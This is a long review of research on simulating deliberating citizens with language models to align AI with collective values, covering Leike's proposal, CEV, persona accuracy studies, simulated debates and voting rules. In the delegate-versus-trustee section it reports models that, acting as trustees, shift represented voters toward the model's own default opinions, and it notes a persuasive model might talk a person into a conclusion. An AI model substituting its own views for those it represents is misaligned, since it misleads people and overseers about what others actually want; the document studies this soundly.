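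Suppose 60% of people would allow Ana's joke, 40% would forbid it, and none of them will ever change their minds. There is no spread, because each person's wish is perfectly predictable. But if developers draw panels of 15 at random and each panel decides by majority vote, about 21% of the panels will forbid the joke.

Now suppose everyone would allow the joke today, but there is an even chance that a wave of ethnic violence will turn almost everyone against such humor. Every panel will allow the joke, although nobody can predict what people will want in ten years.

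Developers would get closer to spread by keeping the same participants and running the discussion many times, with the arguments in a different order and the briefing in different words. Let S be the share of a panel that would allow the joke. Its variance over all panels and all runs is

Var(S) = M + R,

where M is the variance between the average results of different panels, and R is the average variance when the same panel runs again. M shows how much depends on who takes part, and R how much depends on the course the discussion happens to take. Rerunning each panel only once, with new members, mixes the two together.

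R is still a poor substitute for spread. It includes only the variation that the model reproduces, so if the model plays Tom more consistently than he really behaves, R will be too small. Developers can't easily check this, because the real Tom will remember his first discussion when he comes back for a second. R also covers only hours of talk, so it doesn't measure how people might develop over decades.

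### Fidelity against idealization

Leike wanted both fidelity and idealization, but each idealization makes it harder to find out whether the model has played the person correctly.

| Change to the simulated Tom | How to check it against the real Tom |
|---|---|
| None | Ask Tom the question |
| He has read a balanced briefing | Give Tom the briefing, then ask him |
| He has discussed the question with a panel for ten hours | Convene the panel |
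| He compromises with people he normally avoids | Persuade Tom to meet them and to try |
| He has studied ethics for ten years | Wait ten years, and see only one of the ways his studies could have gone |
| He reasons far better than any human | No real person can serve as a check |

Yudkowsky's general safety rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. Developers would have to rely on indirect evidence for the last two rows of the table.

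They could show the real Tom what his idealized version concluded, and why. If he readily agrees, the conclusion is at a short distance in Yudkowsky's sense. However, a persuasive model might talk Tom into agreeing with a conclusion he would never have reached. One safeguard is to have the model argue for the opposite conclusion to other people like Tom. If those people agree just as readily, Tom's agreement is not good evidence.

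Developers could also test the method on changes of view that have already happened, by giving the model what people said before a university course or a deliberative poll and checking whether it predicts what they said afterward. Success would justify some trust in predictions of similar changes, but much less in predictions about people who think better than anyone alive.

### Smarter participants with the same values

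Leike left open how to make simulated people smarter without changing their values. Yudkowsky's rule was to accept the changes the person would endorse. This rule is not enough for Leike's purpose, because a person may endorse a change in their values.

The line between better reasoning and new values is often unclear. Suppose Tom opposes a new drug because he has misread a trial and thinks the drug kills one patient in a hundred. A smarter Tom reads the trial correctly, learns that the drug kills one in a million, and approves it. He still cares about the same things. Suppose instead that he approves the drug because he now thinks a death caused by a drug is no worse than a death from the untreated disease. He may have corrected an error or adopted a different moral view, and people who agree on all the facts could disagree about which.

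Developers might require the smarter Tom to agree with the real Tom on simple cases, where the real Tom already knows all he needs to. This would catch large changes in values. But the smarter Tom may notice that two of the real Tom's simple answers contradict each other, and a strict version of the test would stop him from giving up either one.

Leike suggested eventually replacing each human participant with an AI system that is much smarter than people but closely aligned with that person. Aligning AI with society would then reduce to aligning a smarter-than-human AI with an individual, a problem his research already dealt with. Such an AI would act for Tom much as a lawyer acts for a client who knows less law. It would not have to talk or think like him, and he could question and correct it.

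When Tom doesn't understand a question, he can't give his AI instructions as a client would give a lawyer. The AI must then either guess how he would vote or work out which vote would be best for him.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long debated the same choice for human representatives. A delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee uses independent judgment about what is best for them. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gives up his judgment in favor of their opinion betrays them. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025) link delegates to models that imitate people, and trustees to models that pursue a person's inferred or idealized goals. They mention Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as a further step in the trustee direction.

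They had GPT-4o write 100 biographies of varied, fictional Americans. Four models then voted for these people on contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, and on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes vote and after a no vote. In one version, it gave a score u from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers added up the scores as

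U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅.

The trustee voted yes if U was higher for yes than for no. When α is close to 1, the 2050s count almost as much as the present, but when it is small, the near future decides the vote. In another version, the model gave only a short-term and a long-term score. Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own default position on every policy, without giving it a biography.

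On contested policies, the trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved toward the model's own position. For Claude Sonnet, agreement with the default rose from 57% of votes as a delegate to 72% as a trustee, and for GPT-4o it rose from 63% to 83%. Average support for more immigration into the United States went from 59% to 92%. Fulay and colleagues found that the size of the change depended on whom the model represented:

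| Fictional voters | Agreement with the model's default as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

If a smarter Tom changes his mind in the same way, he may be borrowing the model's opinions. The votes don't prove this, because well-informed Republicans might really move in that direction. Trustees also moved toward expert opinion where experts agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%, the kind of improvement that "knew more" should bring. But every model's default matched the experts on these subjects, so the experiment can't show whether a model worked out what an informed voter would want or gave its own default position.

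The trustee's method also differs from extrapolated volition because it estimates a person's future welfare, and a person who knew more might still put a principle above their own welfare. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could check either kind of vote against a real person's. The result is therefore better read as a warning about idealized simulations than as a measurement of their bias. The gap between delegate and trustee on contested policies was larger for the bigger model from each company, so better models may not fix the problem.

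Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between respecting people's stated views, as a delegate does, and using the best available knowledge, as a trustee does. Leike's scheme is closer to the delegate, and each idealization moves it toward the trustee. Developers could at least show this effect by running every question with and without idealization and publishing the difference. They could also send a question to real people when idealization brings the verdict closer to the model's default answer.

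### Predicting what people write about wisdom

Oleg Trott (2024), in the LessWrong post *Alignment*, proposed a simpler method that needs no recordings or panels. He suggested telling a very good language model to do what some person X, after careful consideration, would have wanted it to do. X is the person as they were before superintelligent AI existed, so the AI gains nothing by manipulating the living person. A commenter replied that Trott had reinvented CEV for a single person. The commenter added an objection that also applies to idealized participants, which is that even with a good goal, builders must still make a machine that pursues it faithfully and is good at working out what X would have wanted.

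Another commenter objected that a model trained to predict internet text, when told to do what X would have wanted, will instead produce whatever text would probably follow that instruction on the internet. For the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", the most likely continuation is fiction, because no such factory exists. If someone asks for plans for a working fusion power plant, the most likely text is wrong, because nobody knows how to build one. A more capable model would only predict the fiction or the error better.

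Trott replied that one could just as well dismiss humans as clumps of molecules, and that a language model absorbs the knowledge of millions of authors. The commenter accepted that the model has this knowledge but denied that the model would use it as Trott hoped. A detailed physical simulation of someone picking an apple shows that event, but an accurate prediction of internet text about a prompt factory does not show what happens in one.

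Leike's fine-tuning answers part of this objection. His model learns from recordings of real people trying to reach a decision, so on a familiar kind of question its most likely output is what such people would say. But nobody has recorded a Tom who has thought about ethics for ten years or reasons better than any human. To simulate him, the model has to draw on what people have written about wise characters. It may make him calm and moderate because writers often portray wisdom that way, while the real Tom might have become angrier and more radical.

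Developers can also train models to go beyond what people have written by rewarding correct answers. This works well when someone can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof, but there is no answer to check against when a model predicts what Tom would think after ten years of reflection.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) object to an assumption they find behind CEV and much other work on alignment. They call it the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people would come to agree if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability, and were free of bias and coercion. They do not discuss Leike's proposal.

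Leibo and colleagues compare the convergence axiom to the one about parallel lines in geometry, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent system. They would drop the convergence axiom and treat disagreement as permanent. They cite research suggesting that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. For example, cultures differ over whether a fair division gives everyone the same or gives more to those who need more, work harder or have higher rank. They also fear that a search for one set of ideal values could become coercive, because it means treating people who do not fit the ideal as mistaken.

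CEV relies on the axiom less than this suggests. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand moral theory for everyone to discover. He also accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results, and did not mind which one resulted as long as the world was a nice place to live. The AI was supposed to hold back where people's wishes did not agree. If Leibo and colleagues are right about how much disagreement would remain, such an AI would avoid this objection but might do very little.

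Commenters under Trott's post had a similar argument. One of them collected earlier objections to CEV, including a point from the writer Marcello that a person's mood when they hear an argument can affect whether they trust it, so small accidents could send the same person toward different values. The researcher Richard Ngo had added that there is no single correct way to make a human smarter, so whoever does it must make arbitrary choices.

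Another commenter agreed that CEV could not produce a single best answer, but thought that many possible futures would be wonderful compared with the present, and that picking one of them at random would be a very good outcome. Someone in the thread also suggested that extrapolation might stay fairly consistent for a person twice as smart who thinks for ten times as long, and become inconsistent only with much greater resources. That would favor modest idealization, which is also the only kind developers have much hope of checking.

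Deliberative polls give a little evidence about the early part of this process. In the polls that Hewitt and colleagues used, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed slightly, which suggests that disagreement can shrink when people learn and talk together, but not that it would soon disappear. The polls do not show what would happen after years of reflection.

Leike's scheme does not require convergence, but it may still apply one verdict too widely. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to fit their context, adapt continually, and answer to several overlapping authorities, and they want communities to shape the rules for the systems they use. They point out that a mildly offensive joke may be acceptable from an assistant for comedy writers but unacceptable from one that gives technical support.

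The scheme can include some of this. A simulated panel's input includes Ana's conversation, which shows that the joke is for a wedding, and developers could choose background texts from the community that uses a particular chatbot. They would still need a wider decision when one community's rules affect outsiders. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and they rely on courts, legislatures and habits of compromise to handle such conflicts. These can hold a society together even when the losing side still thinks it was right.

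## Whether simulated people hold and change views as real people do

Leike thought the most meaningful test of his simulation was whether its verdicts matched those of real mini-publics, but a verdict can match by accident. Suppose seven of ten real people oppose Ana's joke at first, and three of them change their minds during the discussion, so the panel allows it by 6 to 4. A simulated panel might start at 6 to 4 for allowing it and never move. Its verdict would match, even though it got both the initial opinions and the effect of the discussion wrong, and on the next question those two errors might not cancel out.

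In a faithful simulation, participants must start with the opinions real people hold, change them because of what others say, and reach the group decision real people would make. Researchers have tested all three requirements, though mostly in separate experiments and mostly with models not trained for the task.

### Opinions before anyone speaks

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated South Koreans start with the same opinions as real ones. They used 640 personas, or written profiles of invented people, each giving an age, sex, region, education, occupation and household, followed by a life story. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, played every persona and chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, four about the environment and four about the country's low birthrate. The questions came from two national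 surveys, each with about 3,000 respondents, so the researchers could compare the model's answers with those of real Koreans.

The share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of survey respondents by an average of 31 percentage points. Almost every persona wanted the government to promote flexible work for parents rather than raise the cap on parental leave pay, but only 61% of respondents did. Just 11% of personas preferred tax benefits for families to cash, compared with 56% of respondents.

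Jang and colleagues then removed information from the prompts. With no persona, the gap was 41 points, and telling the model that it was a South Korean citizen lowered it only to 39. Adding sex, age, education and region lowered it to 30, but adding the life story did not lower it further. This seems to count against Leike's background texts, which are meant to supply what demographic labels leave out, but the life stories described invented people, so they could not contain any real person's reasons for holding an opinion.

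A simulation could get the averages wrong and still get the differences between groups right. To check this, the researchers compared pairs of groups, such as men and women, to see whether the group that favored a position more in the survey also favored it more among the personas. The personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and tied in the rest. They did no better in the 39 comparisons where the real groups differed by more than five points, matching the direction in 14 and reversing it in 19. In one reversal, Koreans aged 60 and over were slightly more likely than those under 30 to want stronger penalties and enforcement to protect the environment, but the oldest personas were the least likely to want them.

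The personas were also too much alike. When Jang and colleagues used the original environmental questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices almost half the time, compared with 4% to 8% of the time for two real people matched in the same way. Even a panel of personas with many different ages and occupations would therefore have few of the disagreements found among real people like them.

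The other five models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Qwen, had average gaps of 23 to 31 points, and none got the direction of group differences right in more than 51 comparisons. A smaller test with American personas gave a gap of 33 points, so the problem is not limited to Korea.

### What a model needs to know about a person

Simulations do considerably better when they are based on long interviews with real people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on current issues, with follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and again two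 weeks later.

The newest version of the study used Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to predict each person's answers to 150 of the survey's questions. The researchers varied the information they gave it about each person and withheld the answers it had to predict.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
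| Demographic labels | 60.4% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same information, with a smaller model fine-tuned for the task | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a reasonable upper limit, because a simulation can hardly be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with themselves. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites this project's earlier, often-quoted result that interview-based simulations reached 85% of people's own consistency. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because on the current figures, giving everybody the most common answer reaches 75% by the same measure. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency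 a simulation closes. Simulations based on the interview alone close half of it, and those based on the interview and the survey answers close two-thirds.

The results suggest that developers could base Leike's background texts on interviews. The paragraph that people wrote about themselves was almost useless, but when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, the remaining 1,300 words or so, not much more than the page or two Leike had in mind, still gave 67.1% accuracy. The problem is probably less the length of a background text than what people think to include. Tom, for example, might write about his surname and his comedy club but not mention religion unless someone asked. Developers could use the interview transcript or a summary of it, which did nearly as well in the study as the full interview.

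Even the best simulations made people too uniform. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% of that of the real ones when the simulations used demographic labels, and 87% when they used interviews and surveys. The simulations also tied other attitudes too closely to political ideology. The average correlation was 0.26 among the real people, 0.57 in simulations from labels and 0.38 in simulations from interviews and surveys. A simulated panel would therefore have too few people who, like Tom, combine views that don't usually go together.

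Fine-tuning helped, but that model had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on. Leike's simulated participants would face questions that nobody had answered. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* mentions a more relevant success with SOCRATES, a model fine-tuned on individual responses in experiments. In studies absent from its training, its distribution of answers was 26% closer to the human distribution than its base model's was.

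*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a website where AI agents use background information to represent real users. Each user's agent interviews them and keeps written notes, which the researchers call its memory. The agent can then join new discussions while the user is away and write an opinion from these notes. The user can also ask it to join a particular discussion, in which case the agent first interviews them on that topic.

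Opinions from memory resembled each other more than opinions from topic interviews did, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649 on a measure where 1 means identical in direction. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same four words. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and nobody knows how similar the users' own unaided opinions would have been. Still, it suggests that general notes about a person leave the model to fill in much of their opinion on a new topic. Interviewing people about each topic helps, but Leike's scheme is meant to answer questions without asking anyone.

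Habermolt users can inspect and change what their agents write, yet only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. The other agents may have represented their users well, but the simpler explanation is that few users checked. If Leike wants Tom to judge his own imitation, Tom will probably have to be paid to read what it writes.

### Whether discussion causes the change

Real people change their minds in organized discussions. The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, and his colleagues have found that substantial changes in average opinion are not uncommon in such polls, according to a summary by Hewitt and colleagues. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large polls, found that the support participants voiced in discussion strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when they gave good reasons. Participants also shifted relative to one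 another instead of all moving in the same direction. The link between voiced support and opinion change is only a correlation, and people may voice support for a view they were already moving toward, but it is what one would expect if participants listen to each other.

Jang and colleagues put simulated participants in groups of six, usually with three on each side of a debate. Each participant spoke once in each of three rounds, after reading everything the others had said. Before the debate and after every round, the researchers asked each one privately which side it was on. By the end, 41% to 50% of participants had changed sides, depending on the model.

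They then ran the same groups as monologues. Each participant again made three statements and answered the same private questions, but could read only its own earlier statements. Still, 39% to 44% of participants changed sides. In five of the six models, debates and monologues ended with nearly the same number of participants on each side, with an average difference of less than half a participant out of six. On one question about housing support, GPT-6-sol's debates ended with an average of 5.70 participants on the first side and its monologues with 5.55.

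Participants can influence one another even when debates and monologues produce similar averages. The debate and monologue versions of a GPT-6-sol group differed by about a third of a participant more than two runs of the same monologue did. Most of this difference came from the one question on which the personas had been fairly evenly divided. So the other participants had some effect, but much of the opinion change would have happened without them. Repeated questioning alone does not explain the change either. When GPT-6-sol's participants answered the survey again without making any statements, 16% of answers changed, but the groups stayed close to an even split.

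The experiment shows that changed minds in a debate transcript are poor evidence of persuasion. It doesn't prove that the simulated participants react less to others than humans do, because Jang and colleagues did not ask real people to write monologues. Real Koreans might also change their minds after explaining their views three times with no one else taking part.

Two further tests make the changes look less human. In the first, the researchers added one line to the opening prompt, restating which side the participant was on. With GPT-6-sol, the share of simulated participants who changed sides dropped from about half to 1% or less. With the other models, it dropped to between 1% and 27%. If developers can turn opinion change on and off with one line, the amount of opinion change in a simulation is weak evidence of how open-minded the real people are.

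In the second test, each participant received an argument against its current position, with one of three labels or none. GPT-6-sol's participants switched sides 18% of the time when the argument was attributed to another participant, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 75% when it had no label. They switched 93% of the time when it was falsely labeled as their own last statement. Real people may trust an expert more than a stranger, but they usually remember which side they have just argued for. Jang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which simulated partisans drifted toward the underlying model's own opinion, whatever persona they had.

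### Too much agreement, or the wrong kind

In other experiments, models reacted to each other too strongly. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used recordings of 100 groups that had discussed the Wason card selection task, a logic puzzle in which players see four cards and must decide which to turn over to test a rule. Shao created one simulated participant for each real one and gave it that person's answer from before the discussion.

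In the 45 groups where every real person had spoken, 51% of the human discussions ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of those simulated by a DeepSeek model in its ordinary chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode, where the model works through a problem before it answers. Shao then hid the simulated participants' messages from each other. Across all 100 groups, agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so it had depended heavily on the messages. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, because most participants reached the same answer separately.

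The agreement did not show that the model had solved the puzzle. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple", 74% of the groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer. A puzzle with a correct solution is very different from a value question, but the experiment shows that unanimity can arise in two ways, and developers could mistake either for a successful discussion.

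Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, examined value questions using 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Groups of five simulated participants answered the same questionnaire as the citizens, and in two-thirds of the 1,980 runs they also discussed the topic. On a measure of how much answers differed within a group, the citizens started at 18.8 and the simulated groups at about 6.5. Discussion reduced the citizens' score to 17.6 but slightly increased the simulated groups' score.

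The low starting diversity is unsurprising because in most groups all five participants were copies of one model with identical instructions. Groups that mixed models from different companies still reached only about 9.5. Mixing models is therefore not an adequate substitute for background texts, but this comparison did not include simulations that have them.

Flechtner also measured whether discussion made people's preferences fit their reasons. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as fairness or cost, and rank several policies. For each pair of participants, one calculates how strongly their ratings correlate, r(C), and how strongly their rankings correlate, r(P). With n pairs in the group, the Deliberative Reason Index is

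DRI = 1 − (2/n) × Σ |r(C) − r(P)|.

The score is high when people agree about preferences to the same degree that they agree about reasons, so a group can score high without reaching consensus. If the correlation between Tom and one other person were 0.8 for reasons but only 0.1 for preferences, their score would be −0.4.

The index rose by about 0.10 in the citizens' assemblies, compared with 0.03 in the simulated groups that had detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The largest gain was on a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle, and scores fell on more ethical topics such as begging in Uppsala. Yet the simulated discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 for respect and justification, close to the human score of 2.98. Jang and colleagues similarly found that debates in which nobody changed sides scored as high on most measures of quality as debates in which many did. People who read a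 simulated discussion therefore could not tell from its tone whether it had persuaded anyone.

In a small pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the simulated participants personas based on clusters of real citizens' answers. Their starting answers were now further apart (27.7) than those of real citizens. After discussion, the simulated participants agreed more about the considerations but no more about the policies. Real citizens had come closer on both, and more so on the policies. Flechtner infers that the models adjust their reasons to fit their preferences. The figures are also consistent with participants politely accepting each other's points while keeping their original rankings.

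### Training on recorded discussions

In almost all these simulations, researchers prompt an ordinary model with a description of a person and ask it to play that person. Leike wanted to train the model on recordings of people deliberating instead. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to doing this, and its results are more encouraging.

The study's participants were Americans recruited online. Each group of four discussed one controversial statement, such as "Euthanasia can be justified". Participants first privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 and gave their reasons. Each then chatted with the other three one at a time, writing a short public post before each conversation. At the end, they privately rated their agreement again. Sessions lasted about half an hour. The final data cover 2,788 people in 697 groups and 107 topics.

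The researchers made a simulated twin of each person, using that person's demographic details, first rating, reasons and first post. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to predict what the real people wrote next, then used it to simulate whole discussions for groups that were not in the training data.

| Change in the spread of opinions within a group | Public posts | Private ratings |
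|---|---|---|
| Real people | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Model without fine-tuning | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.11 | −0.06 |

Without fine-tuning, simulated participants' private opinions moved together more than three times as much as real people's did. After fine-tuning, they moved together slightly less than real people's. The fine-tuned participants also shifted toward their conversation partners by a more realistic amount. For example, one real participant began by calling the mainstream news biased and owned by billionaires, and still thought so at the end. The ordinary model's version of this person said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while the fine-tuned version continued to complain about billionaires.

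The improvement also appeared in two other small models and on 32 topics not in the training data, which matters because the simulated participants in Leike's proposal would constantly face new topics. But errors were larger when the model continued from its own earlier messages than when it was given what the real people had said. These errors may accumulate further over the ten or more hours of a real mini-public.

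The study differs from Leike's scheme in other ways too. The twins knew their person's real starting opinion, which Leike's participants would have to infer from a background text. The groups did not read a briefing or make a joint decision. Some of the statements, such as "Angels are real", concern facts more than values. Chuang and colleagues also did not report sealed monologues, so a fine-tuned participant might have learned how much people typically move without learning which arguments move them.

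### Reaching the same decision

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good representative as a simulated participant that has the same effect on the outcome as the real person, even if it uses different words. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used records of 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions through an AI mediator in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, the mediator drafted a group statement, each person criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it.

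The researchers fine-tuned models to write the criticisms and tested them on people and questions not in the training data. In one example about a wealth tax, a participant accepted the tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The larger fine-tuned model made the same point, while the same model without fine-tuning questioned whether there should be a tax at all.

Replacing all the criticisms in a group with ones written by the fine-tuned models hardly changed participants' agreement with the revised statement, as estimated by another model, while using models without fine-tuning clearly lowered it. The result is favorable, but the task was modest, because the models were given real people's opinions and only had to respond to a draft in a way that fit them. Participants never saw each other's contributions. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so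 some of the models' mistakes did no harm.

Jang and colleagues set a harder test by simulating a decision that a real public had made. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information (wave 1), after presentations and study materials (wave 3), and after a three-day session (wave 4). The researchers built 498 simulated participants from real respondents' wave-1 records, which gave their age, sex, province, occupation and party. They chose records so that the simulated group matched the panel in initial opinions, sex and age. The simulated participants read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in 83 groups of six.

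The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Wave 1 | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
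| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but with all six models the simulated debates ended with a majority for halting it. A forecast that nobody would change sides after wave 1 would have been 2 points off the final result, while the closest model was 10 points off. The monologues again gave results similar to those of the debates.

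Opinion in the real panel changed more than the table suggests, because the table's percentages leave out undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. Most of the visible change came from undecided people making up their minds, and they split between the two sides in much the same proportions as those who had already decided. When the researchers offered the simulated participants an undecided option, between 11% and 67% chose it at the start, depending on the model.

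Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points in wave 1, the models correctly identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. They did far better here than on the eight survey questions, possibly because the profiles now included a political party. Their estimates were still inaccurate, with average errors for groups ranging from 10 to 32 points.

Telling the simulated participants which side their real counterparts had taken in wave 1 brought the final results within about 5 to 16 points of the panel's. This was mostly because the simulated participants took whichever side was in the prompt, even when they had just answered differently, so such a simulation partly repeats the survey it is supposed to predict.

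All six models gave the correct outcome of the real poll when the researchers asked directly, so memorization might have helped them match the panel. It apparently did not, because giving the plant a fictional name moved three models further from the panel and brought none more than 2 points closer.

This test covered one poll on one question, and the simulated participants read only two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, while the real panel had study materials, expert presentations and three days together. Each simulated participant was also based on just five facts about a person, which is far less than a background text provides. The test is good evidence against building a simulated public from brief profiles and an ordinary model, which is the easiest way to do it. It is much weaker evidence about a model trained on hundreds of recorded discussions.

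### An experiment that would test Leike's version

Nobody has yet combined the methods that worked. In a proper test, researchers would interview several thousand people, record them deliberating about a few hundred value questions, and fine-tune a strong model on the recordings with the interviews as background texts. They would then bring in new people and new questions, run the simulation, and publish its predictions before the real discussions began.

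Checking starting opinions is simple, because the new participants can answer each question privately before they talk. To measure the effect of discussion, the researchers would randomly assign people with similar starting opinions to one of three conditions. Some would join a group in which most people support a proposal, others would join a group in which most oppose it, and the rest would read the same briefing and write down their thoughts alone. Two differences matter:

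D = average change after discussion − average change after writing alone

G = average change among supporters − average change among opponents.

D measures how much discussion changes people's views beyond what private thought does, and G measures how much the change depends on who else is in the group. Both should be about the same for real and simulated people. If a fine-tuned simulation of Tom changed its view as much alone as in a group, its D would be near zero. If D for real people was not near zero, the simulation would have failed, even if it got Tom's final opinion right. G is also necessary because D can be small even when discussion matters, if different groups pull their members in opposite directions.

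To test simulated decisions, the researchers would convene two real groups on every question. If real groups agree with each other only 85% of the time, a simulation that agrees with them 80% of the time is doing well. The researchers should also compare the simulation with two simpler methods: the same model without fine-tuning and a count of people's starting opinions. The Shin-Kori result shows that the count can be hard to beat.

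The cost would be manageable. About 125 yes-or-no questions would be enough to measure an accuracy of 80% to within 7 percentage points. At the $10 an hour that Chuang and colleagues paid, having two groups of 12 people deliberate on each question for ten hours would cost $300,000 in wages. Interviews, recordings for training, briefings, facilitators and the people who write alone would cost extra. But the wages are less than the cost of two conventional mini-publics at $200,000 each.

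The simulation might pass the test on decisions but fail on D and G. It could still be useful for forecasting what a panel would decide, but the transcripts would lose much of their value. If the participants would have reached the same conclusions without hearing each other, the arguments Ana reads would not be the reason for the decision.

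## How many simulated opinions become one answer

Even accurately simulated participants may still disagree when the discussion ends. Under CEV, an AI would act only where people's wishes converge, but Ana needs an answer even if the participants disagree, so developers have to choose a rule for combining their opinions. Leike named three options without choosing one: discussion until the participants reach a compromise, an ordinary or ranked vote, and quadratic voting.

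### Compromise and ordinary votes

Leike was not sure that every value question has a workable compromise. A unanimity rule also gives the most influence to whoever is least willing to change position. If nine participants accept a gentle joke and Tom insists on a refusal, the nine must give way or go without a verdict. Developers could make the simulated Tom more flexible, but then they would be partly responsible for the agreement. Simulated participants may also agree too easily, as happened in Shao's replays of human discussions.

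For an ordinary vote, the simulated participants read the whole discussion and each choose an option. If there are more than two options, the participants can rank them, but then the result can depend on how the rankings are counted. Suppose four of ten participants want ChatGPT to refuse Ana's request, four want it to write the joke she asked for, and two want a gentler joke, which the other eight rank second. Counting only first choices gives a tie between refusing and writing the original joke. Repeatedly eliminating the option with the fewest first choices removes the gentler joke in the first round. But if the options are compared in pairs, the gentler joke wins, because it beats each of the others by 6 to 4.

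None of these counts reflects how much anyone cares. Leike noted that ordinary voting tends to work against minorities with strong views, which is why he also considered quadratic voting.

### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, each participant has a budget of credits and can buy several votes on the same question, but n votes cost n² credits. One vote costs one credit, two cost four, and three cost nine.

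Suppose ten participants with nine credits each choose between two policies. Policy A lets ChatGPT write jokes about nationality, and policy B forbids them. Six participants mildly prefer A and spend one credit each. The other four, who have often been the target of such jokes, strongly prefer B and spend all nine credits each.

| Policy | Supporters | Credits each spends | Votes each buys | Total votes |
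|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

A wins a simple majority vote by 6 to 4, but B wins the quadratic vote by 12 to 6.

The squared price gives people a reason to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. If each vote is worth v credits to someone, n votes bring a net benefit of vn − n², which is greatest when n = v/2. Someone who cares three times as much therefore buys three times as many votes. At a flat price of one credit per vote, everyone who valued a vote at more than one credit would spend their whole budget, and the count would not show which of them cared more.

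This reasoning assumes that people can spend their credits on something else. If the nine credits expire after this question, the six supporters of A have no reason to save eight of them. Everyone then buys three votes, and A wins 18 to 12. Each budget therefore has to cover several questions.

Real people can also trade votes, and Leike thought the resulting hidden market would be very hard to suppress. Quadratic voting makes such trades especially tempting because one person must spend 81 credits to cast nine votes, while nine people casting one vote each spend only nine credits in total. Someone who cares intensely about an issue can therefore gain a lot by offering others money or a later favor to vote their way.

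Leike pointed out that developers could prevent simulated participants from trading favors. Developers control every message that the copies of the model exchange, so they can have each copy vote in private. They could also give each copy a list of 20 questions and let it divide its credits among them in one sitting, so that it never interacts with the other copies again and can't return a favor.

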